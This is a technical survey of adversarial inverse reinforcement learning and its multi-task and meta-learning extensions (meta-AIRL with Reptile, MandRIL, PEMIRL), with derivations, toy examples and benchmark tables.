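# Meta-learning and multi-task extensions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

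## Learning one reward from demonstrations, and why several tasks break it

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced it for a single task, where all demonstrations share the same goal and the method learns one reward. Later methods extend AIRL to demonstrations of many tasks, often without task labels, and aim to infer a new task's reward from very few examples.

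Learning a reward is more useful than only copying the behaviour because a reward can transfer to changed conditions. A program that copies a robot arm's motions fails once somebody moves the table, but one that has the arm's objective can look for new motions that achieve it.

### From demonstrations to a reward

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, dynamics T(s′|s, a) that give the probability of each next state s′, a distribution over starting states, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and running it produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much of a given reward as possible, while inverse reinforcement learning tries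 to infer the reward from an expert's trajectories.

Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) partly addresses this problem by specifying how behaviour depends on reward. In a deterministic environment, its model gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Two paths with equal reward are therefore equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The learner then picks the reward that makes the observed paths most probable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, the best-fitting weights make the model's expected feature totals equal the demonstrated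 ones.

Their test used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, roughly 13,000 trips before filtering, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. The most likely route under the learned reward shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The trips had different destinations, but the learner knew each one, so it could use a single set of road preferences for all of them.

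Fitting such a model requires a sum over every possible path. Ziebart and colleagues could compute this sum because they had the road map. Nobody can compute it for a walking robot with continuous joints and unknown dynamics, so AIRL uses sampling instead.

### The discriminator

AIRL alternates between training a policy and training a discriminator, a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The discriminator has a prescribed form:

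D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Only f is learned here. The term π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy assigns to the action, and the algorithm plugs it in. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy and collect trajectories.
2. Fit D by logistic regression, with expert data as one class and the policy's data as the other.
3. Set the policy's reward to log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π.
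4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The −log π term rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, so the policy solves the maximum-entropy version of the problem with f as its reward. At equilibrium, the classifier can do no better than chance, so D equals ½ everywhere and exp f must equal the expert's action probabilities.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a closely related method that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, uses the same adversarial training but doesn't restrict the discriminator's form. Its discriminator also ends at ½ everywhere, but because π doesn't appear in its formula, no reward can be extracted from it, and GAIL yields a policy without a reusable reward.

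What AIRL extracts in this simple form is still not much good for transfer. If f is the log of the expert's action probabilities, it is what reinforcement learning calls the advantage: how much better an action is than the state's value under optimal behaviour. An agent that maximises it in an altered environment earns its reward for repeating the expert's old actions. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

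f(s, a, s′) = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here r(s) is the reward to keep, and it depends only on the current state. The rest is the potential term, which is meant to absorb everything else.

### Shaping, and when AIRL recovers the true reward

The potential term takes its form from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function Φ of the state. This property is called shaping invariance. It holds because the added terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of addition may change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) later characterised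 the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

This lets reward designers use shaping to speed up training without changing the optimal policy. It also makes rewards harder to infer, because demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the true reward from a shaped version of it. The difference doesn't show until the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues give a small example in which, from state S, action a leads to a good state A and action b to a bad state B, and both states lead back to S. A learner could assign the reward to the actions instead of the states, +1 for a and −1 for b, and the optimal policy would be the same. If the two actions' effects are then swapped, an agent with the action-based reward keeps choosing a and so keeps returning to B.

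They call a learned reward disentangled if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics in question. Their recovery result is that AIRL finds r(s) equal to the true reward plus a constant, and h(s) equal to the optimal value function (the expected future reward from each state) plus a constant. It needs these conditions:

- the true reward depends on the state alone, and so does the learned r;
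- the dynamics are deterministic;
- the dynamics are decomposable;
- the training contest reaches its optimum.

Two states are linked if some state can reach either of them in one step, and the dynamics are decomposable if chains of these links connect every state with every other. A grid where the agent must move to a neighbouring square at each step can fail this condition. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so the squares reachable from any given square all share a colour and no chain connects white squares to black ones. The dynamics become decomposable if the agent can also stay where it is.

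*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this condition "overly restrictive" and hard to verify, and replaces it with a condition on the rank of the matrix of state-to-state transitions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rank condition and gives a counterexample with three states. The agent never leaves either of the outer two, and from the middle one it moves to each of the three with probability one third. The states are all linked, yet the demonstrations do not determine the potential. The counterexample works if the successor is chosen at random. If the middle state's three moves are instead separate deterministic actions, the requirement in Fu and colleagues' argument applies to each action separately, and the potentials must be equal. The recovery result therefore still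 holds for deterministic dynamics, but Fu and colleagues' more general statement for random dynamics seems too broad.

Much of this depends on the assumption that reward is a function of state alone. Without it, demonstrations under one set of dynamics identify the reward only in part, and the remedy is to observe the same expert under at least two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a single expert is enough for the reward to transfer to small changes in the dynamics, and conditions under which two or more are enough for it to transfer to any change. Variety in the environment therefore helps to identify a reward, but all of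 these results assume that the reward itself stays the same.

### The two transfer tests

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks that later papers have reused. In the first, a point mass has to reach a goal in a small maze. It must go around a wall on the left during training and on the right at test time. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forward, and at test time its two front legs are shrunken and disabled. In both cases, they froze the learned reward and used it to train a new policy in the altered environment. GAIL doesn't recover a reward, so they ran its old policy unchanged. The scores are means over five runs, measured on the true reward, and higher is better.

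| What drives the agent | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward works about as well as the true one. In the ant task, it gets the ant to crawl forward on its hind legs, which nothing else learned from demonstrations managed, but the score is well under half of what the true reward gives. On Half-Cheetah, a running benchmark with no transfer to a changed environment, restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's score from 1839.8 to 891.9, compared with a state-action reward.

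### Two goals in one pile

The reward can differ between demonstrators. Suppose an agent picks one of five cells in a row, numbered −2 to 2, and the episode ends when it stops there. Half the demonstrators want cell 2 and half want cell −2, and each one's reward is minus the squared distance from the goal. Under the maximum-entropy rule, a demonstrator who wants cell 2 stops there 72% of the time, in cell 1 27% of the time, and in cell 0 about 1% of the time.

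Suppose we pool all the demonstrations and fit one reward of the same shape, −(x − c)², with c free. The fit is best when the model's average stopping place matches the demonstrated average, which is 0, so c = 0. The learned reward peaks in the centre cell, and an agent that follows it stops there 56% of the time, although hardly any demonstrators did.

The agent still heads for the wrong end in half its runs when each cell has its own free reward value and the agent reproduces the pooled demonstrations exactly, so the shape of the reward doesn't explain the failure.

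| Reward the agent follows | Stops on cell 2 | Average score when cell 2 is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the cell-2 demonstrations only | 72% | −0.32 |
| One reward for the pile, single peak | 1% | −4.50 |
| One reward for the pile, free value per cell | 36% | −7.15 |

By symmetry, the numbers are the same for cell −2. The more flexible reward does worse on average than the crude one because squared distance penalizes going to the wrong end more than staying around the middle. More data would not help, because neither reward has an input that indicates which goal applies on a given day.

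The same thing happens at a larger scale. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, trained plain AIRL on pooled demonstrations in four simulated domains and reported that it learned an "average" reward and policy. On an ant that has to walk either forward or backward, depending on the task, it scored 127.6, which is 18% of the way from a random policy (−55.7) to the expert (968.8). It reached 72% in a maze with varying goal positions, and 51% and 66% on two robot-arm tasks. Performance was worst where the tasks require opposite movements, which is consistent with the toy case, though four domains are limited evidence of a pattern.

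Varied demonstrators do not always need separate rewards. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) fitted reward models to 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. Adding a hidden variable for each vessel to an AIRL-style reward lowered the likelihood of held-out decisions by 16.5%. The model's inputs already included the destination, the ice and the ship's physical characteristics, which explained most of the apparent differences between vessels. The taxi study worked for the same reason. I would treat this result cautiously, because both nonlinear models generated routes 12 to 14 times too long, and a variable inferred from a ship's other voyages cannot capture intentions that change from one voyage to the next. Still, it indicates that pooling demonstrations breaks a single reward when what differs between them is missing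 from the reward's inputs.

### Adding the missing input

The usual remedy is to add a variable m for the task or intention behind a demonstration, so that the reward becomes r(s, m). Papers also call m a context, a latent code or an intention. In the toy case, m would take two values, and the fit would give c = 2 for one and c = −2 for the other, exactly the demonstrators' rewards. Fu and colleagues proved their recovery result for a reward without m, and the result does not automatically hold for r(s, m).

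Usually nobody has recorded m, so the model has to infer it. An encoder is a network q(m|τ) that takes a demonstration and returns a probability distribution over task variables. Nothing so far obliges the reward to use what the encoder supplies. Training can settle on a reward that ignores m and fits the average as before, and to prevent this many methods add a term based on mutual information. The mutual information between m and a trajectory τ measures how much seeing the trajectory reduces one's uncertainty about the task:

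I(m; τ) = E[log p(m|τ) − log p(m)]

With two equally likely goals, the mutual information between m and the trajectory is at most one bit. In the toy case it is about 0.99 bits for the demonstrators, because stopping on any cell other than the centre leaves little doubt about the goal. It is zero for an agent whose reward ignores m. Adding a mutual information term to the training objective encourages the model to produce trajectories from which the encoder can recover m.

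The variable can be continuous or discrete. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates methods that embed each task as a point in a continuous space from "multi-intention" methods, which sort demonstrations into a fixed number of clusters and learn a reward for each. Clusters are easier to inspect, but only a continuous variable can represent a goal position between those in the training data.

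Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks so that it does well on those tasks, while meta-learning trains a model on several tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. In the first phase of meta-learning, called meta-training, the model learns from demonstrations of many tasks. In the second, called meta-test, it gets a few demonstrations of a task that was not in meta-training.

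### What counts as adapting

Meta-test can evaluate either policy generalization or reward adaptation. In policy generalization, the encoder infers m from the new demonstration, and the meta-trained policy, which also takes m as an input, runs without further training. In reward adaptation, the inferred m goes into the reward, and a new policy is trained on that reward, often under changed dynamics. A method can pass the first test without a usable reward, as GAIL does for a single task. Only the second test, which includes the moved wall and the disabled ant, shows whether the reward captured the goal. *ConTraIRL* (2026) runs this kind of test on unseen combinations of dynamics and goals, optimising a policy on the learned reward and scoring it on the true one. Scoring a reward by prediction alone can mislead. In the Arctic study, the simplest reward, a linear one, was the worst at predicting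 the next move but produced by far the most realistic complete routes.

Claims that a method adapts "quickly" need similar care, because adaptation uses three kinds of resources, and a method can need little of one but a lot of another.

The first is the number of demonstrations the new task requires. Training AIRL from scratch can take many demonstrations. Fu and colleagues used 50 per task in their imitation benchmarks. In robotics, each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues designed their method to need fewer demonstrations by choosing the conditions under which the expert performs. They report learning an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than their baselines.

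The second part is the number of update steps needed to get from those demonstrations to the new reward. AIRL has to repeat its entire adversarial training. A method that meta-learns a good starting point for the reward still takes some gradient steps. A method with an encoder may need none, since one pass through the network gives m and therefore the reward.

The third is the number of environment steps needed to train a policy on the new reward. An encoder doesn't reduce this number, which can be large. In Fu and colleagues' ant experiments, a single policy update used 10,000 steps. The number also depends on the learning algorithm and on how the reward was learned. Zhang and colleagues recommend PPO for the policy during AIRL's adversarial training and SAC for training on the finished reward, because SAC reuses old data and so needs fewer steps. The discriminator tends to fit the current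 policy's behavior and lose the signal that guided earlier, less skilled versions, which a new policy needs because it starts out unskilled. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by mixing trajectories from the previous 20 rounds into the discriminator's training data.

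## Meta-learning a starting point for the reward: Reptile with AIRL

AIRL normally starts its reward network from random weights, so each new task needs a full training run and enough demonstrations to support it. Gradient-based meta-learning can reduce both by keeping the algorithm and using earlier tasks to find starting weights that are close to a good reward for each of them. The new task's demonstrations then change these weights through ordinary gradient steps, so each task ends up with its own copy of the network instead of sharing one that takes an extra input m.

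### MAML and Reptile

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, MAML. Let θ be the shared starting weights and L_i the loss on task i. An inner update adapts the weights to the task:

θ_i′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

An outer update then changes the starting weights so that the adapted weights do better:

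θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ_i′)

Here α and β are step sizes. The outer loss uses data held out from the inner update, so θ improves only if adaptation generalizes. Since θ_i′ contains a gradient, the outer update needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation when the inner loop has many steps.

Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) introduced in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, needs neither second derivatives nor held-out data. It samples a task, trains on it for k steps from the current starting weights φ, and moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result φ̃:

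φ ← φ + ε(φ̃ − φ)

With k = 1, this is the same as training on the average loss over all tasks. With more steps, the update includes an extra term, which Nichol and colleagues derive with a Taylor expansion for small step sizes. This term favours weights at which different batches from the same task produce similar gradients, so that a step on one batch also helps on another. MAML's update contains the same term, but its coefficient is four times as large relative to that of the average-loss term. Reptile saves time and memory, but *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that it doesn't directly optimize for fast learning and may perform a bit worse than MAML in some settings.

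The five-cell example from the previous section, with its reward −(x − c)², shows how an initialization differs from a pooled reward. By symmetry, Reptile settles around c = 0, the same value that pooling gave, but here it is only a starting point. One gradient step of size 0.5 on demonstrations for cell 2 moves c to 1.71 and raises the share of runs that stop on cell 2 from 1% to 58%. A second step raises it to 66%, compared with 72% for the demonstrators.

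Meta-learning can improve little in a reward with one parameter, but in a neural network it can also prepare the internal features. Nichol and colleagues illustrate this with sine waves of random phase, which average to zero everywhere. Before adaptation, their Reptile-trained network outputs roughly zero, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points of a new wave, it closely approximates the whole curve.

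### Reptile around AIRL

In *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Habryka (2018) apply Reptile to AIRL's reward network. They assume that each demonstration is labeled with its task.

They first tested a simpler way to share information between tasks, in a 9 × 9 gridworld with known dynamics. They fitted separate reward weights θ_i for each task and added a penalty, ½λ‖θ_i − θ̄‖², which keeps each task's weights close to the average θ̄. The three reward functions assigned the same values to dirt, grass and lava but different values to gold and silver. With 1,000 demonstrations for each of the other two tasks, the method recovered a near-optimal policy for the target task from two demonstrations in all five runs. Fitting the target task alone took at least 50 demonstrations even in the best run.

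The penalty is less suitable for a neural network, because a small change in one weight can alter the reward a lot while a large change in another does almost nothing. Gleave and Habryka therefore used Reptile, which they chose for its low computational cost. Their procedure, meta-AIRL, repeats three steps:

1. Sample a task and its demonstrations.
2. Start the reward network at φ and run N steps of AIRL.
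3. Move φ part of the way towards the resulting weights.

For a new task, AIRL starts from the final φ. AIRL also trains a policy, and these steps don't specify how to initialize it. Gleave and Habryka tried two options. One re-initializes the policy at random for every sampled task, which they expected to work only where a random agent can reach most states. The other keeps a separate policy for each meta-training task and resumes training it when the task is sampled again. If a task hasn't been sampled for too long, its policy may fit the current reward poorly, so they recommend training on small groups of tasks at a time.

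They tested both versions on a modified Mountain Car, a control task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Their valley has a goal flag on one side and a decoy on the other. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, touching the decoy loses 100, and either ends the episode. In the fixed test, the goal is always on the left in one task and on the right in the other. In the variable test, the flags swap sides at random between episodes, and the tasks differ in whether the red or the blue flag is the goal.

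In the fixed test, both meta-AIRL and ordinary AIRL came close to the optimum, so meta-learning had little to add. In the variable test, ordinary AIRL didn't reliably find a good policy even with 100 demonstrations, and meta-AIRL failed too. Reptile can learn a useful starting point only if training on each task makes progress. Ordinary AIRL failed on a single task, and the state already includes the positions of both flags, so pooling doesn't explain the failure. Gleave and Habryka conclude that AIRL works well only when the expert has one characteristic way of behaving. They suspect mode collapse, in which an adversarially trained generator covers only some of the behaviour it should imitate. Their evidence comes from one environment, which is weak support for such a general conclusion.

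A new policy trained on the learned rewards also failed from most random starting points, even when the policy that AIRL had trained alongside the reward did well. The reward network had overfitted to its own policy. The method therefore mostly failed at reward adaptation, even though its scores are the best of five runs and the fine-tuning task was one of the two meta-training tasks. It also still required a lot of training, since each meta-training update takes N rounds of AIRL with newly collected trajectories, and a new task needs more rounds. Methods that infer a task variable avoid these repeated reward updates.

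### A reward initialization without the adversary

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had better results with an initialization, in a setting where they could do without adversarial training. Their method, MandRIL, applies MAML to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a finite set of states and actions and known dynamics. The loss gradient with respect to the reward in each state is

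∂L/∂r(s) = expected visits to s under the current reward − average visits to s in the demonstrations

If the demonstrators visit a state more often than the current reward predicts, the update raises that state's reward. MandRIL computes the expected visits with dynamic programming, so it doesn't need to train a policy network alongside the reward. The outer update uses a loss that measures how well the adapted reward explains held-out demonstrations. To compute the gradient of this loss, MandRIL must also compute how the expected visits change with the reward.

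The first test domain, SpriteWorld, consists of maps that the reward network receives as images. Each task has one goal object and two obstacles, and the agent prefers dirt to grass. To test reward adaptation, Xu and colleagues adapted the reward to demonstrations on one map, rearranged the objects, and planned with the learned reward on the new map instead of training a policy. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL outperformed the other methods, including on maps with objects absent from meta-training. Training from scratch did as well once there were 20 or more demonstrations.

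The second domain has 1,413 tasks in simulated houses, where the agent sees first-person images. It must either navigate to a target or pick up an object and take it somewhere. Each held-out task comes with five demonstrations. The table shows how often the best policy under the learned reward succeeded, averaged over three runs. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions without learning a reward.

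| Method | Pick, training houses | Navigate, training houses | Pick, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Reward pre-trained on the average gradient, then fine-tuned | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| Reward trained from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
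| MandRIL after adaptation | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

MandRIL's initial reward is poor at both kinds of task, and the improvement comes from adaptation. Pre-training on the average gradient did worse than no pre-training. MandRIL's advantage is 8 to 10 percentage points on the harder pick task and 1 to 3 points on navigation. Xu and colleagues also report overall success rates of 77.3% in the training houses and 82.6% in new ones, but these don't match their breakdown by task. Given the mix of tasks implied by the other four rows of the table, MandRIL's overall rates should be about 72% and 80%, which roughly halves its lead over training from scratch.

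Adaptation took few gradient steps, up to 20 in SpriteWorld and up to 10 in the houses, but each one requires solving the whole planning problem again. This is feasible on a map with 400 cells and known dynamics, but not for a walking robot. Xu and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work.

Xu and colleagues interpret the starting weights θ as a prior over rewards. Taking only a few steps keeps the adapted weights near θ, much as a Gaussian prior centred on θ would. Gleave and Habryka's gridworld penalty imposes the same preference explicitly. Taking few steps is exactly equivalent to using a Gaussian prior only when the log-likelihood is quadratic in the weights, and Xu and colleagues call the equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks.

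### Adapting the discriminator and the policy together

Gleave and Habryka suggested that meta-learning the policy as well as the reward might help. Wang, Li and Chan (2021) did this in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*. Their version, also called Meta-AIRL, applies Reptile to both the discriminator and the policy, so a new task starts with two networks that have trained together.

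The discriminator gets 50 updates for each policy update, so that it provides a useful reward early on. Reptile then moves the discriminator's starting weights halfway towards the average of the weights trained on each task, and the policy's starting weights a quarter of the way. Meta-training ran for 2,500 iterations.

The tasks are lane changes in simulated traffic by drivers with different styles. At each step, the agent chooses which gap between cars to aim for and whether to move over now. Its input is a list of 44 numbers, including the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Wang and colleagues meta-trained on a conservative and a neutral style, with 3,000 demonstrations of each, and tested on an aggressive style with between 5 and 50 demonstrations. Adaptation took ten update iterations. If these followed the training schedule, they included 500 discriminator updates and ten policy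 updates.

With about ten demonstrations, the adapted agent completed nearly all of its lane changes and outperformed both baselines. One baseline trained on both styles together before fine-tuning on the aggressive one, and the other trained AIRL from scratch. Wang and colleagues also compared each agent's driving over 300 test episodes with the expert's. The table gives the distance between each agent's distribution and the expert's, where zero means they match.

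| Quantity | Meta-AIRL | Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | AIRL from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Maximum speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Minimum acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The comparison with pre-training is the most informative because both methods had data on the same two styles, but two training tasks and one test task are too few to show how the method behaves across a range of tasks. Wang and colleagues also report higher total rewards for Meta-AIRL, but they calculate these from a learned discriminator rather than a true reward that would put the three agents on a common scale.

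These results concern the adapted policy. Wang and colleagues did not test the adapted reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it, so their results don't show whether it would pass that test, which Gleave and Habryka's rewards mostly failed. Wang and colleagues' f(s, a) also lacks the separate potential term that Fu and colleagues added to make rewards transfer.

### The split between reward and potential

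None of these experiments tests how a shared initialization affects AIRL's split between the reward and the potential term, so the following discussion relies on analysis. It applies to MAML or Reptile combined with the full form, f = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The discriminator's loss depends on r and h only through their combination f. MAML's outer update sums these losses across tasks, and Reptile averages the weights learned by minimizing them. Neither method compares r across tasks, so the meta-objective does not require r to encode the information about the goal on every task. After a few steps, h may encode part of it instead.

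For example, suppose r and h are tables with one entry per state, γ is 0.9, and fitting the demonstrations requires a higher f on a single transition from s to a different state s′. The derivative of f is 1 with respect to r(s), −1 with respect to h(s), and 0.9 with respect to h(s′). A gradient step that raises f by 1 raises r(s) by 0.36, and the potential term supplies the other 0.64. This split would be the same whether or not the goal was the reason f had to change. In a neural network, it would depend on the architecture and the step sizes.

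Fu and colleagues' recovery result applies only when training on the new task reaches its optimum. Under its usual conditions, the result then determines the split between the reward and shaping terms, wherever training started. Meta-learning aims to stop after a few steps, so the result doesn't cover the partly adapted reward it produces.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out a version of AIRL whose reward depends on states and actions. With such a reward, the split of f into r and the potential term γh(s′) − h(s) is not unique, even at the optimum. In a deterministic environment, one can move any γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from r to the potential term without changing f. If r and h are tables, gradient steps never move along this direction, so the adapted reward keeps any arbitrary shaping in the initialization.

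Forcing all tasks to share one h wouldn't solve the problem, because h should equal the optimal value function, which depends on the goal. MAML's outer loss could help if one adapted on demonstrations from one environment and then scored r alone on demonstrations of the same goal under different dynamics. This would penalize solutions that store goal information in h instead of r. Reptile has no outer loss, so it can't include this check.

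### Later work

Few later methods combine AIRL with a learned initialization. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites only one gradient-based method, by Xu and colleagues, in its overview of few-shot inverse reinforcement learning, along with three methods that infer a task variable. Liu and Zhang also object that meta-learned rewards typically require access to every training task's environment. For example, a robotics team may have recordings of cleaning in many differently furnished rooms but be unable to recreate the rooms. The objection applies to both versions of meta-AIRL, because they collect new trajectories on each training task.

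*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses a learned prior, but no discriminator. It penalizes each task's reward weights for moving away from a shared set, much like Gleave and Habryka's gridworld method, and learns that shared set from many tasks. During meta-training, it runs a full reinforcement learning algorithm to recompute the policy after every reward update, so the inner loop still requires a lot of computation.

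MAML has also been used for rewards that don't come from demonstrations. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses it to initialize reward models for personalized language models, treating each user as a task with little feedback. Fitting a reward model to recorded feedback requires no new trajectories, so the inner updates avoid much of the work they require in AIRL. For reinforcement learning, where adaptation does need new trajectories, *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) replaces the inner gradient steps with weight changes computed from a natural-language description of the task.

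## PEMIRL: inferring the task and its reward from one demonstration

PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from demonstrations of several tasks without task labels. Its reward network takes a task variable m as an extra input. For a new task, an encoder infers m from one demonstration, and the reward network needs no further training. Methods that learn a starting point for the reward, by contrast, require demonstrations grouped by task and must train the reward further for each new task.

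### What the learner knows

PEMIRL assumes that the task m behind each demonstration comes from a prior distribution p(m). An expert then produces a trajectory τ with a policy that is optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense, for the true reward r(s, a, m). All tasks share the same states, actions, starting distribution and dynamics.

The learner is given only the trajectories, not the prior, the dynamics or the task behind any demonstration, and it can't get more demonstrations from the expert. It can run its own policies in the environment, so meta-training still requires a simulator or a robot.

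The learner must produce an encoder q(m|τ) and a reward f(s, a, m). Given a new demonstration of a task m′, it samples m̂ from the encoder, and f(s, a, m̂) should have the same optimal policies as the true reward r(s, a, m′). The sample m̂ need not equal m′, because any encoding of the tasks works if the encoder and the reward both use it.

This aim is weaker than transfer because it concerns only the dynamics that all the tasks share. PEMIRL relies on the form of its reward network, described below, to avoid learning rewards that fail when the dynamics change.

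Yu and colleagues call the demonstrations "unstructured", meaning that they have no task labels or groupings. The term confused one of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers. The tasks themselves are quite structured, since they differ only in their rewards. The reviewer suggested varying the dynamics during meta-training as well, for example by placing the wall randomly. A policy that takes m as an input might then work after the wall is moved, without any learned reward.

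### Why the reward can ignore m

For each task, the learned reward defines a distribution over trajectories, just as in single-task maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

p_θ(τ|m) = (1/Z(m)) · p₀(s₁) · Π T(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) · exp Σ f(s_t, a_t, m)

Here θ stands for the reward network's weights and p₀ for the distribution of starting states. The product and the sum run over the steps of the trajectory, and Z(m) makes the probabilities add up to one.

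Yu and colleagues warn that the obvious approach, running AIRL with m as an extra input to the reward, the policy and the discriminator, could produce a reward that does not depend on m. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which extends PEMIRL to large populations of agents, explains that AIRL would treat the inferred m as a constant, so nothing in its likelihood objective would tie the reward to m.

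Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted this. The reviewer argued that a discriminator that uses m can detect backward walking paired with the m of a forward demonstration, so the policy would have to use m too. The reviewer proposed dropping the information term and training the encoder through the adversarial losses instead.

I think the reviewer's argument works only if the encoder is already informative. If the encoder returns the same distribution over m for every demonstration, m contains no information about the task, and the discriminator gains nothing by using it. If the reward ignores m, the adversarial losses don't depend on m, so they give no gradient for improving the encoder. Training can stay in this state even though a better solution exists. When Yu and colleagues left out the information term in a maze experiment, the learned reward failed to train a good policy, which supports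 keeping the term, at least in that experiment.

### Deriving the objective

PEMIRL therefore maximises the mutual information I_θ(m; τ) between m and trajectories generated under the learned reward, rather than the expert's trajectories. The formula for this contains p_θ(m|τ), the model's probability of each task given a trajectory. Computing that probability requires the unknown prior and the intractable Z(m), so PEMIRL uses the encoder q(m|τ) instead.

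Two conditions have to hold for this to work. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero only when they match. Let p_E(τ|m) be the expert's distribution over trajectories for task m. The conditions are A = 0 and B = 0, where

A = E_{m∼p(m)} KL( p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m) )

B = E_{τ∼p_θ(τ)} KL( p_θ(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ) )

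If A is zero, the learned reward reproduces the expert's behaviour on every task. Minimising A is the usual maximum-likelihood fit, averaged over tasks. If B is zero, the encoder infers tasks correctly from the model's trajectories. At meta-test, however, the encoder gets an expert's trajectory. B alone doesn't cover that case, but A and B together do. The expert and the model share the same prior over tasks, so if their trajectories match for every m, the correct inference from a trajectory is the same for both.

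A Lagrangian turns such conditions into penalties, with weights called multipliers:

minimise −I_θ(m; τ) + α·A + β·B

Yu and colleagues set both multipliers to 1. The intractable posterior then appears once in −I and once in B with opposite signs, and it cancels:

−I_θ(m; τ) + B = E[log p(m) − log p_θ(m|τ)] + E[log p_θ(m|τ) − log q(m|τ)]
= E[log p(m)] − E[log q(m|τ)]

The term E[log p(m)] depends only on the prior, so they drop it as a constant. What remains is

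maximise −A + L_info, with L_info = E_{m∼p(m), τ∼p_θ(τ|m)}[log q(m|τ)]

L_info measures how well the encoder recovers the m that generated a trajectory. With a perfect encoder, L_info equals the mutual information minus a constant.

The construction comes from *The Information Autoencoding Family* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2018), which shows that many generative models minimise a Lagrangian of this kind with fixed multipliers. One example is InfoGAN, an image generator that takes a hidden code as input. Its objective combines the mutual information between code and image, the encoder's error, and the mismatch between generated and real images. PEMIRL does the same for trajectories, except that it matches them separately for each m. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a proper Lagrangian method adjusts the multipliers during training. With fixed multipliers, the solution generally need not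 satisfy the constraints, so PEMIRL's objective encourages A and B to be small without guaranteeing that they reach zero.

### Lemma 1: getting trajectories from the reward

Both parts of the objective involve p_θ(τ|m), which can't be sampled directly because Z(m) sums over every possible trajectory. AIRL already provides an approximation for A. PEMIRL keeps AIRL's discriminator and only adds m as an input to its two functions, which become f(s, a, m) and π(a|s, m).

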